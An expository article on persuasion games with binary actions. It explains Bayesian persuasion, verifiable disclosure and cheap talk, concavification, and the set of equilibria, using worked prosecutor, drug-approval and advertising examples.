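# Persuasion Games with Binary Actions: Which Outcomes Are Equilibria Between a Sender and a Receiver

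## A sender, a receiver and a yes-or-no decision

A persuasion game is a model from game theory in which one party, the sender, controls what another party, the receiver, learns before she makes a decision. The sender cares about the decision but cannot pay the receiver, threaten her or decide for her, so he can influence her decision only by changing what she believes. With binary actions, she chooses between yes and no, as when a regulator approves or rejects a drug, an employer decides whether to hire a graduate, or a judge convicts or acquits. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (Titova and Zhang, 2025) lists economic models of the drug and hiring cases, along with others in which politicians try to persuade voters and governments try to persuade citizens.

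An equilibrium is, loosely, a pattern of behaviour in which neither party would gain by acting differently, given what the other does. Persuasion games often have many equilibria. The outcomes they can produce depend mainly on what stops the sender from lying and how closely the sender's interests match the receiver's.

### States, payoffs and the threshold

The receiver's best action depends on a fact she does not know, called the state and written θ. There may be two states (the drug works or it does not) or a continuum (how well it works). Before any communication, the sender and receiver assign the same probabilities to the states, called the prior. When the receiver learns something, she revises the prior into her posterior.

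Payoffs are numbers that record how much each party likes each combination of action and state. For a yes-or-no decision only one feature of the receiver's payoffs matters, namely how much better or worse approving is than rejecting. Titova and Zhang write this net payoff from approval as

δ(θ) = u(approve, θ) − u(reject, θ),

where u is the receiver's payoff. In a good state δ is positive, and she would approve if she knew the state. In a bad state δ is negative and she would reject. Usually she doesn't know, so she multiplies δ in each state by the probability she gives that state, adds up the results, and approves if the sum is positive. A sum of exactly zero leaves her indifferent. What she does then, her tie-breaking, matters a good deal more than one would guess.

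With two states the sum has two terms. If μ is her probability of the good state, she is willing to approve when

μ · δ(good) + (1 − μ) · δ(bad) ≥ 0,

which rearranges to

μ ≥ −δ(bad) / (δ(good) − δ(bad)).

The right-hand side is her threshold, the lowest probability of the good state at which she is willing to approve. The threshold is 1/2 if her loss from a wrong approval equals her gain from a right one, and 9/10 if the loss is nine times the gain.

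The standard example comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2009), a working paper published in a journal in 2011. A prosecutor wants a judge to convict a defendant, who is either guilty or innocent. Both assign guilt a prior probability of 0.3. The judge gets 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, so δ is +1 if the defendant is guilty and −1 if he is innocent, and her threshold is 0.5. The prosecutor gets 1 from a conviction and 0 from an acquittal, whatever the truth. Convicting corresponds to approving, and guilt is the "good" state only in the sense that the judge then wants what the prosecutor wants. Without further information, she acquits because 0.3 is below 0.5.

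### Learning from evidence

The judge updates her belief using Bayes' rule, which says that the probability of guilt after a signal equals the probability of guilt and the signal together, divided by the probability of the signal. Suppose a forensic test returns a match for 80 percent of guilty defendants and 20 percent of innocent ones. Of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty, and 24 of those match; 70 are innocent, and 14 of those match. Since 24 of the 38 defendants who match are guilty, the judge's posterior after a match is about 0.63, and she convicts. Of the 62 who don't match, 6 are guilty, so her posterior is about 0.10, and she acquits. A rule that gives the probability of each signal in each state, as this test does, is called an information structure or an "experiment".

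But the judge also has to consider how the evidence reached her. If the prosecutor shows her every match and hides every failure to match, she should count his silence as evidence. Game theorists handle this reasoning with perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which consists of a strategy for each player and the receiver's beliefs after every message she might get. Titova and Zhang set out four conditions for the case in which the sender knows the state and cannot lie. First, in every state the sender picks the messages that serve him best, given how the receiver will react. Second, the receiver picks the action that is best for her, given her beliefs. Third, those beliefs follow from the prior and the sender's strategy by Bayes' rule wherever possible. Fourth, when a message rules out some states, she gives those states no probability, even if she never expected the message.

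The qualifier "wherever possible" is needed because a message that the sender's strategy never produces has probability zero, and Bayes' rule would then require dividing by zero. The theory therefore leaves the receiver fairly free in what she believes after such a message. Those beliefs can sustain an equilibrium, because the sender avoids a message if the receiver would draw an unfavorable conclusion from it. This freedom is one reason persuasion games can have so many equilibria.

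### What binds the sender

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the prosecutor can commit to an investigation and to reporting what it finds. Before he knows the state, he publicly chooses an information structure (whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order, what to ask an expert witness), and he must by law report the full result, whether or not it helps him. He may choose any investigation, including one that often points to guilt when the defendant is innocent. This is a strong assumption, which Kamenica and Gentzkow defend with cases such as a public taste test against a rival product, where the audience sees the result for itself, and a school that fixes a coarse grading policy in advance.

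A sender with verifiable messages cannot bind himself in this way. He speaks after learning the state, and he may withhold information but may not say anything false. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, describes a salesman who holds several pieces of data about his product. He can report or conceal any of them but cannot misreport them, perhaps because a demonstration would expose him or because of truth-in-advertising laws. Formally, a message is a set of states, and the sender may send it only if the set contains the true state. A prosecutor who knows that the defendant is guilty can send {guilty}, which proves guilt, or {guilty, innocent}, which is true but reveals nothing and so amounts to silence. If the defendant is innocent, the prosecutor can send {innocent} or stay silent, but he cannot send {guilty}. Titova and Zhang credit the approach to Milgrom and two of his contemporaries,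 the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart.

In cheap talk, the sender knows the state and can send any message in any state without directly affecting its payoff. The model goes back to Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, who found that in equilibrium the sender divides the range of possible states into parts and, in effect, reports only which part contains the true one. Miura (2012), in *Strategic Communication Games*, explains why cheap talk and verifiable messages lead to such different predictions. A cheap-talk message has no literal meaning, so the same words can mean different things in different equilibria. A verifiable message carries some meaning in every equilibrium, because the sender can send it only in certain states.

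Kamenica and Gentzkow fit all of this into one model by attaching a cost to each message. If every message costs the same whatever the sender knows, the game is cheap talk. If true messages are free and false ones infinitely costly, it is Milgrom's game. Under commitment, the sender decides beforehand what information there will be to report, and anything short of a complete report is infinitely costly.

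The outcomes of these cases differ greatly even in the smallest example. Kamenica and Gentzkow calculate that a prosecutor with commitment can obtain a conviction 60 percent of the time. With verifiable messages, he obtains one 30 percent of the time, because a judge who sees no proof of guilt infers that the prosecutor has none. With cheap talk, he obtains no convictions, because he would call any defendant guilty.

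### One name for two games

The term "persuasion game" now covers two of these models. Milgrom coined it ("what I call a persuasion game") for the one with verifiable messages, with regulatory decisions, courtroom battles and sales encounters in mind. In their 2009 draft, Kamenica and Gentzkow still used it in his sense and called their own, wider class of games "persuasion mechanisms". Since their 2011 article, many economists have used it for the game with commitment, including Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin in *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* (2024). *Screening for Choice Sets* (2026) applies the term to a model like Kamenica and Gentzkow's, with two states and a receiver who approves when her belief is at least one half.

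The older usage is also still in use. Forges and Koessler, in *Long Persuasion Games*, define persuasion games by the expert's ability to certify his information. Miura (2014) does the same in *A characterization of equilibrium set of persuasion games with binary actions*, though readers could easily take the title to mean that the paper is about commitment. The quickest way to tell the two kinds of game apart is to check when the sender chooses. If he chooses an information structure before he learns the state, the game is one of commitment, and "Bayesian persuasion" is the unambiguous name. If he learns the state and then decides which evidence to show, it is a game of verifiable disclosure.

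### The equilibrium set

Titova and Zhang define an outcome as a list of the probabilities of each action in each state. With two actions, the list needs only the probability of approval in each state, written α(θ). The equilibrium set consists of every outcome that some equilibrium of the game produces.

Much of the literature covers only one equilibrium in this set. Kamenica and Gentzkow consider only the sender's preferred equilibrium, partly because this guarantees that the sender has an optimal choice and partly because it makes different games comparable. Lipnowski and colleagues accept this restriction for finding the most a sender could get, but not for prediction or design, because assuming that the receiver breaks ties in the sender's favour in effect selects the sender's preferred equilibrium, and the conclusions may not hold in the others. This seems right, since someone writing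 reporting rules for an interested party has more use for the worst equilibrium than for the one that party prefers. Miura's dissertation similarly considers the receiver's interests. In his example, an investor asks a consultant about the state of the economy and, when full disclosure is impossible, wants to know the second-best and worst cases.

There is more than one way to measure the set, and the measures need not agree. Compare three things that the judge might learn:

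| What the judge learns | Conviction rate, guilty | Conviction rate, innocent | Prosecutor's payoff | Judge's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |
| The forensic test | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| The truth | 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

The prosecutor prefers the test to full disclosure of the truth, and the judge prefers the opposite, so any claim about "the best equilibrium" has to specify which of them it is best for.

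The most detailed measure is the outcome itself. When the receiver's action is certain in every state, the outcome can be described by the approved set W, the set of states in which she approves. W contains only guilt when the judge learns the truth, and it is empty when she learns nothing. The forensic test's outcome can't be described this way, because innocent defendants sometimes match. Lipnowski and colleagues measure the set by the sender's payoff. Miura uses the receiver's expected payoff before anyone knows the state, which he interprets as a measure of how much information is transmitted. Payoffs are easier to compare than sets of states, but they lose detail, because quite different approved sets can give the receiver the same payoff.

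### What two actions simplify

An investigation may produce lab reports, transcripts and hours of testimony, but almost all of that detail can be removed without changing the verdict. We can replace every signal that leads the judge to convict with the single message "convict", and every other signal with "acquit". After "convict", she knows only that one of the old convicting signals occurred, so her new posterior is a weighted average of the old ones. Each of those was at least 0.5, so the average is too, and she still convicts. The same argument works for "acquit", so every defendant faces the same chance of conviction as before. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove the result for any number of actions. With two actions, it means that a recommendation to approve or reject can replace any information without changing the receiver's decision.

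The condition that the receiver wants to follow the recommendation is called obedience. With μ₀ for the prior, she follows "approve" if

Σ μ₀(θ) · α(θ) · δ(θ) ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over all states, and she follows "reject" if the same sum with 1 − α(θ) in place of α(θ) is zero or less. In the prosecutor's case the condition for "convict" is

0.3 · α(guilty) ≥ 0.7 · α(innocent).

At least half of the defendants the judge convicts must be guilty. The condition for "acquit" then holds too, because she would acquit on the prior alone.

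A yes-or-no decision also simplifies the sender's preferences. If he wants approval in every state, and his payoff is 1 for approval and 0 for rejection, his expected payoff is the probability of approval. If his preferences vary with the state, he and the receiver can disagree in only two ways. He may want a yes where she would say no, or a no where she would say yes.

The reduction to recommendations works only if the sender knows the receiver's threshold. If the judge might secretly require a probability of 0.7, merging a signal that leaves her at 0.6 with one that leaves her at 0.8 could change the verdict. Obedience also doesn't depend on what the sender wants. Titova and Zhang show that every equilibrium outcome of the game with verifiable messages is obedient, but an obedient outcome need not be an equilibrium, because a sender who already knows the state may have a better message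 to send. A prosecutor who has committed in advance can't switch to that message, so the inequality above is the only limit on what he can achieve.

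## The best information structure for a sender who can commit

A prosecutor who can commit has infinitely many investigations to choose from. Kamenica and Gentzkow simplify his problem by considering only the beliefs that each investigation can leave the judge with.

### Choosing posteriors instead of signals

Evidence affects the verdict only through the judge's posterior. Each signal leads to one posterior and occurs with some probability, so every information structure amounts to a lottery over posteriors. The forensic test described earlier gives the judge a posterior of about 0.63 with probability 0.38 and about 0.10 with probability 0.62. Two investigations that produce the same lottery are worth the same to the prosecutor, so he can choose the lottery first and then find an investigation that produces it.

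Not every lottery is possible. If we multiply the judge's posterior after a signal by the probability of that signal, we get the probability that the signal occurs and the defendant is guilty. Adding these products over all signals gives the probability that the defendant is guilty, which is the prior. For the forensic test the sum is 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.30. Kamenica and Gentzkow call a lottery Bayes plausible if it meets this condition:

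Σ τ(μ) · μ = μ₀,

where τ(μ) is the probability of posterior μ and μ₀ is the prior. No investigation can make a rational judge more convinced of guilt on average. If some results raise her belief, others must lower it.

The converse also holds: every Bayes-plausible lottery comes from some information structure. To build it, the prosecutor lets the signal that should lead to posterior μ occur in state θ with probability

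π(signal | θ) = μ(θ) · τ(μ) / μ₀(θ).

A judge who applies Bayes' rule to that signal arrives at μ, as intended. Pan, Tambe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver*, call this two-way result the "splitting lemma" because the sender in effect splits the prior into several posteriors. The judge's rationality places no other limit on the sender. If the judge decides only at the end, the sender gains nothing by spreading the investigation over several rounds, because only the distribution of her final beliefs matters and a single well-chosen test can produce the same distribution.

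### Concavification

The prosecutor's payoff is a step function of the judge's posterior. It is 0 below 0.5, because the judge acquits, and 1 from 0.5 upwards, because she convicts. At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she convicts.

We can use the same graph to find the prosecutor's expected payoff from any investigation with two possible results. We plot his payoff at each of the two posteriors and join the points with a straight line. The line's height at the prior of 0.3 is his expected payoff, because the weights that average the posteriors to 0.3 also average the payoffs. For the forensic test, the line runs from a payoff of 0 at a posterior of 0.10 to a payoff of 1 at 0.63, and its height at the prior is 0.38. Under full disclosure, it runs from 0 at certain innocence to 1 at certain guilt, and its height at the prior is 0.3.

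The prosecutor wants the line that is highest at the prior of 0.3. Its left end should be at a posterior of 0, which is as far left as possible, and its right end at 0.5, the lowest posterior at which the judge convicts. At the prior, this line has a height of 0.6, the maximum possible.

Doing the same for every possible prior gives a new curve, which here rises as 2μ up to μ = 0.5 and then stays at 1. This curve is the smallest concave function that is never below the original payoff, and its value at the prior is the highest payoff the sender can get. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler called it the concavification in their work on repeated games, where a player with private information must decide how much his moves should reveal. Kamenica and Gentzkow acknowledge that their mathematics is very close to Aumann and Maschler's.

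With two states, the prosecutor needs at most two posteriors, because a straight line has two ends. With more states, the graph becomes a surface in more dimensions, and reaching a point on its concavification may require more posteriors. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that an optimal structure never needs to lead to more actions than there are states. If the receiver has only two actions, two signals are enough for any number of states, by the merging argument from the previous section.

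### The prosecutor's optimal investigation

The graph gives a posterior of 0.5 with probability 0.6 and a posterior of 0 with probability 0.4, which average to the prior of 0.3. The formula for π gives the corresponding investigation, in which the incriminating result occurs with probability 0.5 · 0.6 / 0.3 = 1 if the defendant is guilty and 0.5 · 0.6 / 0.7 = 3/7 if he is innocent. Of 100 defendants, the judge convicts all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. She convicts 60 percent of defendants even though she knows that only 30 percent are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

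Kamenica and Gentzkow point out two features of this solution. First, when the judge acquits, she is certain that the defendant is innocent. If the investigation sometimes cleared a guilty defendant, the prosecutor could redesign it to incriminate him instead, which would produce more convictions and make the incriminating result more convincing. Second, the incriminating result raises the judge's belief only to 0.5, where both verdicts are equally good for her. If it raised her belief any further, the prosecutor could let the investigation incriminate a few more innocent defendants without losing any convictions. Versions of both features hold much more generally than in this case of two states and two actions.

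The prosecutor gains because the judge's decision is all or nothing. Lowering her belief in guilt when she would acquit anyway does not hurt him, and it lets him raise her belief to the threshold more often, because her average belief must equal the prior. If she instead set a sentence in proportion to her belief, and he cared only about the average sentence, his payoff would be linear in her belief. Since her average belief is fixed, the average sentence would be too, and every investigation would be worth the same to him. He also has nothing to gain if the prior is already 0.5 or more, because she then convicts without any evidence.

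This result assumes that the sender can choose any information structure, but real tests don't have adjustable error rates. Kamenica and Gentzkow consider a less able prosecutor who cannot carry out the optimal investigation. He gets fewer convictions than an able one, even if the judge is rational and knows that they differ in skill. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that this may partly explain why people spend so much on persuasion.

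### The two-state formula

The result for the prosecutor extends to any prior and any threshold. Let μ₀ be the prior probability of the good state, t the receiver's threshold, P the probability that she approves, and q the probability that the state is good given that she approves. Since she never approves with a posterior below t, q is at least t. The product P · q is the probability that the state is good and she approves, which can't exceed the probability that the state is good. So

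P · t ≤ P · q ≤ μ₀, and therefore P ≤ μ₀ / t.

The sender reaches this bound with two posteriors, 0 and t. The largest possible approval probability is therefore

prior / threshold, if the prior is below the threshold,

and 1 otherwise. Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Regret-Minimizing Bayesian Persuasion*, obtain the same bound from Markov's inequality, a general limit on how often a non-negative quantity can be large when its average is known. Pan and colleagues explain it in terms of waste. A posterior above the threshold wins the same approval as one at the threshold but uses up more of the good state's probability, and a posterior between zero and the threshold uses some of it and wins nothing.

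With the prosecutor's prior of 0.3, the formula gives these results for judges of different strictness:

| Judge's threshold | Share of all defendants convicted | Share of innocent defendants convicted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 75% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 43% |
| 0.7 | 43% | 18% |
| 0.9 | 33% | 5% |

Full disclosure would give 30 percent in every row, so the gain from committing to a well-designed investigation is large when the judge is lenient and shrinks to very little as the judge gets stricter.

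But the prosecutor loses much more by falling just short of the threshold than by slightly exceeding it. If the threshold is 0.5 and he produces a posterior of 0.52, he still gets a conviction 58 percent of the time. If he produces 0.49, he never gets one. Pan and colleagues build on this asymmetry in a model of a receiver who gives too little weight to new evidence, as people often do with advice from algorithms. She moves only part of the way from her prior to the correct posterior, so the sender needs stronger evidence to bring her to her threshold. With a prior of 0.25 and a threshold of 0.6, a sender facing a receiver who updates correctly gets approval with probability 0.25 / 0.6, or about 0.42. If she moves only 70 percent of the way, he needs a correct posterior of 0.75 to bring her to 0.6, and his approval probability falls to 0.33. If she moves less than about 47 percent of the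 way, he cannot persuade her, because even proof of the good state leaves her below 0.6.

### Many states

With more than two states it is easier to work with recommendations than with graphs. The sender chooses α(θ), the probability of recommending approval in each state, and obedience is his only constraint. If he simply wants approval, his problem is to

maximise Σ μ₀(θ) · α(θ)

subject to Σ μ₀(θ) · α(θ) · δ(θ) ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ α(θ) ≤ 1.

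If the receiver would reject without information, the obedience constraint for "reject" holds automatically, as it did for the judge, so we need not write it out.

This is a linear programme, a problem in which the objective and the constraints are weighted sums of the quantities to be chosen. The same approach works for any number of actions. In *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* (2015), the constraint is that each recommended action must be at least as good for the receiver as every alternative. With two actions there is only one alternative, and we can solve the programme by hand. *Information Design with Unknown Prior* (Li and Lin, 2024) shows that the programme is equivalent to a fractional knapsack problem, in which someone maximises the total value of the goods in a bag of limited capacity and may cut the last one to fit. The solution is to pack the goods in order, starting with the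 highest value per unit of capacity.

The sender recommends approval in every good state, because each one adds μ₀(θ) · δ(θ) to the obedience sum. The resulting surplus lets him also recommend approval in some bad states. Doing so in a bad state raises the probability of approval by μ₀(θ) and reduces the surplus by μ₀(θ) · |δ(θ)|. Each unit of approval probability therefore uses up |δ(θ)| of the surplus, which is the receiver's loss from a wrong approval in that state. He starts with the bad state where this loss is smallest and continues in increasing order of loss until the surplus runs out. This usually happens partway through a state, where he then recommends approval only some of the time.

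Suppose a regulator is deciding whether to approve a drug that may be effective, useless or harmful, with prior probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Her net payoffs from approval are +2, −0.5 and −1. Always approving would give her an expected payoff of 0.40 − 0.15 − 0.50 = −0.25, so without information she rejects. Under full disclosure she approves only if the drug is effective, which happens with probability 0.2.

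A company that can commit to a trial design does much better. Recommending approval of the effective drug creates a surplus of 0.40. Recommending the useless one as well reduces the surplus by 0.15, to 0.25. Recommending the harmful one every time would take away 0.50, twice what is left, so the company can recommend it only half the time.

| State | Prior | δ | Approved | Contribution to approval | Contribution to the obedience sum |
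|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | 0.2 | +2 | always | 0.20 | +0.40 |
| Useless | 0.3 | −0.5 | always | 0.30 | −0.15 |
| Harmful | 0.5 | −1 | half the time | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Total | 1.0 | | | 0.75 | 0 |

Approval rises from 0.2 to 0.75. The order in which the company adds the bad states matters. Approval would reach only 0.6 if the company used the whole surplus on the harmful drug first, and about 0.69 if it recommended the useless drug and the harmful one equally often.

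We can check that no other trial design beats 0.75. Obedience means that the sum of μ₀ · α · δ is zero or more, so adding it to the probability of approval can't make that probability smaller:

Σ μ₀ · α ≤ Σ μ₀ · α · (1 + δ).

The factor 1 + δ is 3 for the effective drug, 0.5 for the useless one and 0 for the harmful one. Since α is at most 1, the right-hand side is at most 0.2 · 3 + 0.3 · 0.5 + 0 = 0.75, no matter how the company designs its trial.

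In an earlier version of her paper with Zhang, Titova (2022) uses a swap to show that the order of least harm is right in general. Suppose a sender wins approval in some state while the receiver still rejects in an equally likely state that would harm her less. If he exchanged the two, the probability of approval would stay the same and the obedience sum would rise. He could use the extra surplus to win more approval, so the original plan wasn't the best. So under the best plan, the receiver approves in every state where δ is above some negative cutoff and rejects in every state where it is below. She can approve part of the time only in states exactly at the cutoff. If all the bad states are equally harmful, they are all at the cutoff, and it makes no difference to the sender which of them he includes.

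An advertising example from Kamenica and Gentzkow illustrates the cutoff with a continuum of states. A product has some quality between 0 and 1, and consumers buy it if they expect the quality to be at least as high as the price. Every quality is equally likely, and the price is 0.7. Without information, the expected quality is 0.5 and nobody buys. With full information, consumers buy whenever the quality is above 0.7, which happens 30 percent of the time. The firm's best campaign reveals only whether the quality is above 0.4. Qualities between 0.4 and 1 average exactly 0.7, so consumers buy 60 percent of the time. They are indifferent when they buy, because the expected quality equals the price. When they don't buy, they know that the product isn't worth the price.

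Kamenica and Gentzkow show that concavifying the firm's payoff as a function of expected quality correctly determines whether the firm can gain, but in general gives only an upper limit on how much. In this example the limit is 0.5 / 0.7, or about 71 percent. To reach it, the firm would have to leave the remaining 29 percent of consumers certain that the quality is zero, which they can't rationally believe when all qualities are equally likely.

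### Why the receiver gains nothing

The sender's optimum gives the receiver better information than she had, but it leaves her no better off. Without information she rejects, and her expected payoff is Σ μ₀(θ) · u(reject, θ). If she approves with probability α(θ) in each state, her payoff changes by δ(θ) whenever she approves, so her expected payoff becomes

Σ μ₀(θ) · u(reject, θ) + Σ μ₀(θ) · α(θ) · δ(θ).

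The second sum is her gain from the information, and it is also the left-hand side of the obedience condition.

At the sender's optimum that sum, the receiver's gain, is exactly zero. If it were negative, she would ignore the recommendation to approve. If it were positive, there would be some bad state in which she doesn't always approve, because always approving would give her a negative net payoff. The sender could then recommend approval slightly more often in that state, and she would still obey. He would gain from doing so, which means he wasn't yet at his optimum.

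For example, if the judge acquits everyone, she is right in 70 cases out of 100. With the optimal investigation, she correctly convicts 30 guilty defendants and correctly acquits 40 innocent ones, so she is still right in 70 cases. The investigation replaces 30 wrongful acquittals with 30 wrongful convictions, which are equally bad under her payoffs. In the drug example, full disclosure would have given the regulator a gain of 0.4. The company uses up all of this gain to get approval, first for the useless drug and then for the harmful one.

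The receiver can ignore any information, so none can leave her worse off than her default. The sender's best structure gives her no gain over that default, which makes it one of the worst for her, tied with no information. A cruder test that is worse for the prosecutor may be better for the receiver, as with the forensic test, which gives her a payoff of 0.80. Her zero gain under the sender's best structure depends on the sender knowing her threshold and wanting approval in every state.

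### When the sender's payoff also depends on the state

So far the sender has valued approval equally in every state. Now let s(θ) be the sender's net payoff from approval in state θ. His objective becomes Σ μ₀(θ) · α(θ) · s(θ), and the obedience condition does not change.

If s is positive in every state, the sender still wants approval in every state, but he values some approvals more than others. Li and Lin show that the same procedure works once he ranks the bad states by s(θ) / |δ(θ)|, his gain divided by the receiver's loss. Suppose the company gains 1 from approval if the drug is effective or harmful, but only 0.2 if it is useless, because few doctors would go on prescribing it. The ratio is 0.4 for the useless drug and 1 for the harmful one, so the harmful drug now ranks first. The company uses its whole surplus of 0.40 on the harmful drug, which is approved four times out of five,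 and never recommends the useless one. The probability of approval falls from 0.75 under the old plan to 0.6, but the company's payoff rises from 0.51 to 0.6. By her own payoffs, the regulator still neither gains nor loses on average, although the drugs she approves in error are now all harmful.

The outcome changes more if the sender also prefers rejection in some states. Suppose lawsuits would cost the company more than it could earn from a harmful drug. It then recommends only the effective drug and the useless one. The regulator approves with probability 0.5 and keeps a gain of 0.40 − 0.15 = 0.25. The company's own dislike of harmful approvals protects her, since the obedience condition would still hold if it sometimes recommended the harmful drug too.

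Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that a sender who shares the receiver's preferences discloses everything, while one whose preferences are exactly opposed to hers cannot gain from any information structure. With two actions, the opposed sender's gain from persuasion would be the obedience sum with its sign reversed. Since that sum is never negative, his gain is never positive. They add that the objective need not be the sender's payoff. A government that wanted to design drug trials for the good of patients could solve the same programme with patients' welfare as the objective.

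## The set of equilibria when the sender commits

The judge might face many investigations other than the one that is best for the prosecutor, and she need not break ties in his favor. In *Information Design, Bayesian Persuasion, and Bayes Correlated Equilibrium*, Bergemann and Morris (2016) start with every outcome that some information structure could produce, and only then ask which of these an interested party would choose.

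### Every outcome that information can produce

As we saw earlier, a designer who can commit can achieve exactly the obedient outcomes, whoever he is and whatever he wants.

Bergemann and Morris call such an outcome a Bayes correlated equilibrium. The concept extends Aumann's correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator recommends an action to each player and no player wants to take a different one. Bergemann and Morris add a state that the players don't know, so a recommendation can also reveal information about the state. With one receiver and no private information, their definition reduces to the two obedience inequalities.

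In the prosecutor's example, an outcome is a pair of conviction rates, one for guilty defendants and one for innocent ones. Obedience requires that the innocent rate be at most 3/7 of the guilty rate. If we draw a square with the guilty rate on the horizontal axis and the innocent rate on the vertical axis, the attainable pairs fill a triangle along the bottom edge, with these corners:

| Conviction rates (guilty, innocent) | What the judge learns | Judge's accuracy | Prosecutor's payoff |
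|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Nothing | 0.7 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | The truth | 1 | 0.3 |
| (1, 3/7) | The result of the prosecutor's optimal investigation | 0.7 | 0.6 |

The judge's accuracy stays at 0.7 along the sloping edge from (0, 0) to (1, 3/7), because every additional rightful conviction comes with a wrongful one. Her accuracy is higher everywhere else in the triangle. The forensic test, at (0.8, 0.2), lies inside the triangle. A designer could get the same conviction rates by randomizing among the corners, telling the judge the truth a third of the time, running the prosecutor's investigation 47 percent of the time and telling her nothing the other 20 percent.

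The triangle covers only about a fifth of the square. For example, no evidence could lead this judge to convict 80 percent of the guilty and half of the innocent, because she would then convict 35 innocent defendants for every 24 guilty ones. An outsider who doesn't know what evidence the judge sees can still conclude that she is right at least 70 percent of the time. *Information Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2019) calls this the metaphorical use of information design, because the analyst imagines a designer who doesn't exist in order to find the limits of what could happen.

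The triangle shrinks if the judge has information of her own. Suppose she always sees the forensic test, and the prosecutor, who also sees the result, can only add to it. She convicts the 38 defendants who match, so the prosecutor has no reason to add evidence about them. Among the 62 who don't match, 6 are guilty, and he can design further evidence that incriminates those 6 and 6 of the innocent. The judge then convicts 50 defendants instead of 60 and is right 80 percent of the time. The corners of the new triangle are (1/3, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 2/7). A sender who wanted acquittals could no longer reduce the conviction rate among the guilty to zero, because the judge would still convict some of the defendants who match.

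If the judge's own test were right less than 70 percent of the time in each state, the triangle of attainable outcomes would not shrink at all, because she would acquit even after a match. Bergemann and Morris report more generally that giving the receiver more information never enlarges the attainable set. They also report that one receiver's set is at least as small as another's in every decision problem exactly when she is better informed in the sense of the statistician David Blackwell, meaning that we could reproduce the other's information by adding noise to hers.

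### Letting the sender choose

Now suppose the prosecutor chooses the investigation and the judge may break ties as she likes. An equilibrium must specify her reaction to every investigation he could choose, because he compares his choice with the alternatives. Lipnowski and colleagues require her reactions to be rational even after investigations she never expected. The prosecutor chooses in public, before he knows the state, so his choice reveals nothing about guilt and her beliefs follow from the investigation and its result. She therefore can't deter him from running a convincing investigation by threatening to ignore it. She must give any verdict she strictly prefers, so she can punish him only when she is indifferent.

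This makes it possible to work out how badly an equilibrium can treat him. Let v(μ) be the sender's payoff when the receiver has posterior μ and breaks ties in his favour, and let w(μ) be his payoff when she breaks them against him. Concavifying each function and reading off its height at the prior gives v̂ and ŵ, the most he can get with friendly and with hostile tie-breaking. The sender's equilibrium payoffs are then exactly the interval

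[ŵ, v̂].

Wu (2021), in *Sequential Bayesian Persuasion*, proves this for finitely many states, and Lipnowski and colleagues extend it to infinitely many.

No equilibrium payoff lies outside the interval. The sender can't get more than v̂, his best payoff when the receiver breaks every tie in his favor. If he were getting less than ŵ, he could switch to an investigation that gives him ŵ, or as close to it as he likes, even if the receiver breaks every tie against him.

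Every payoff between ŵ and v̂ is also possible. We can start with the investigation that yields v̂ when the receiver breaks ties in the sender's favor, and gradually move every posterior closer to the prior until she learns nothing. The sender's payoff starts at v̂ and ends at a level that can be as low as ŵ or lower. It may jump where a posterior crosses the receiver's threshold, but there she can choose each action with any probability, which produces the payoffs in between. So each payoff between ŵ and v̂ results from some investigation along the way and some way of breaking ties. If the sender chooses any other investigation, the receiver breaks every tie against him and he gets at most ŵ, so he has no reason to switch.

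Wu's version also applies to outcomes. A sender's investigation and the receiver's reactions to its results can be part of an equilibrium if and only if the reactions are rational and the sender's payoff is at least ŵ. The equilibrium set therefore consists of the obedient outcomes that give the sender at least ŵ. This set may include most of the obedient outcomes or only a single point.

In the prosecutor example, the set of equilibria when the sender commits is a single point. A hostile judge acquits at a posterior of exactly 0.5, so the optimal investigation gets the prosecutor no convictions. But if he incriminates just few enough innocent defendants to raise the posterior after an incriminating result to 0.51, she has to convict, and he gets a conviction 58.8 percent of the time. At a posterior of 0.501 the rate is 59.9 percent, and it approaches 60 percent as the posterior approaches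 0.5 from above. So ŵ and v̂ are both 0.6, and the corner (1, 3/7) is the only point of the triangle that remains.

This also determines how the judge breaks ties in equilibrium. If she sometimes acquitted at 0.5, the prosecutor would get less than 60 percent and would do better with a posterior slightly above 0.5. He could always do better still by moving that posterior closer to 0.5, so he would have no best choice and there would be no equilibrium. The judge must therefore convict when she is indifferent. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she does, but this follows from equilibrium. Lipnowski and colleagues compare this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or refuses. In the only equilibrium that rules out empty threats, the responder accepts an offer of zero, although she would lose nothing by refusing.

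Extra evidence can hurt the prosecutor much more than ties broken against him. *An axiomatic model of robust Bayesian persuasion* (2026) treats these as separate worries, derived from independent assumptions about the sender's preferences. If the judge might learn anything beyond what he planned, he can't guarantee himself more than 0.3, because she might learn the whole truth. In Wu's court example, the extra evidence comes from a defence attorney, who sees the prosecutor's investigation and its result and can then commission her own. If the prosecutor leaves the judge's belief in guilt at 0.51, the attorney can choose an investigation that proves guilt with a small probability and otherwise lowers the belief to just under 0.5, so the judge nearly always acquits. The prosecutor therefore does best to reveal everything at the start.

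### When more information can replace a favourable tie

The prosecutor broke the tie by making his evidence slightly more convincing. Lipnowski and colleagues show that a sender can do this whenever each action that is ever optimal for the receiver is uniquely best for her at some belief, provided that the number of states or actions is finite and the prior gives every state some probability. The sender's only equilibrium payoff is then v̂, whatever his preferences.

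The argument starts from the investigation that is optimal under friendly tie-breaking. At one of its posteriors, the receiver may be indifferent between the action the sender wants and another. By assumption, the action the sender wants is uniquely best at some other belief. Because it is already among the best at the posterior, moving the posterior slightly towards that belief makes it strictly best. Doing this at every posterior removes all the receiver's ties.

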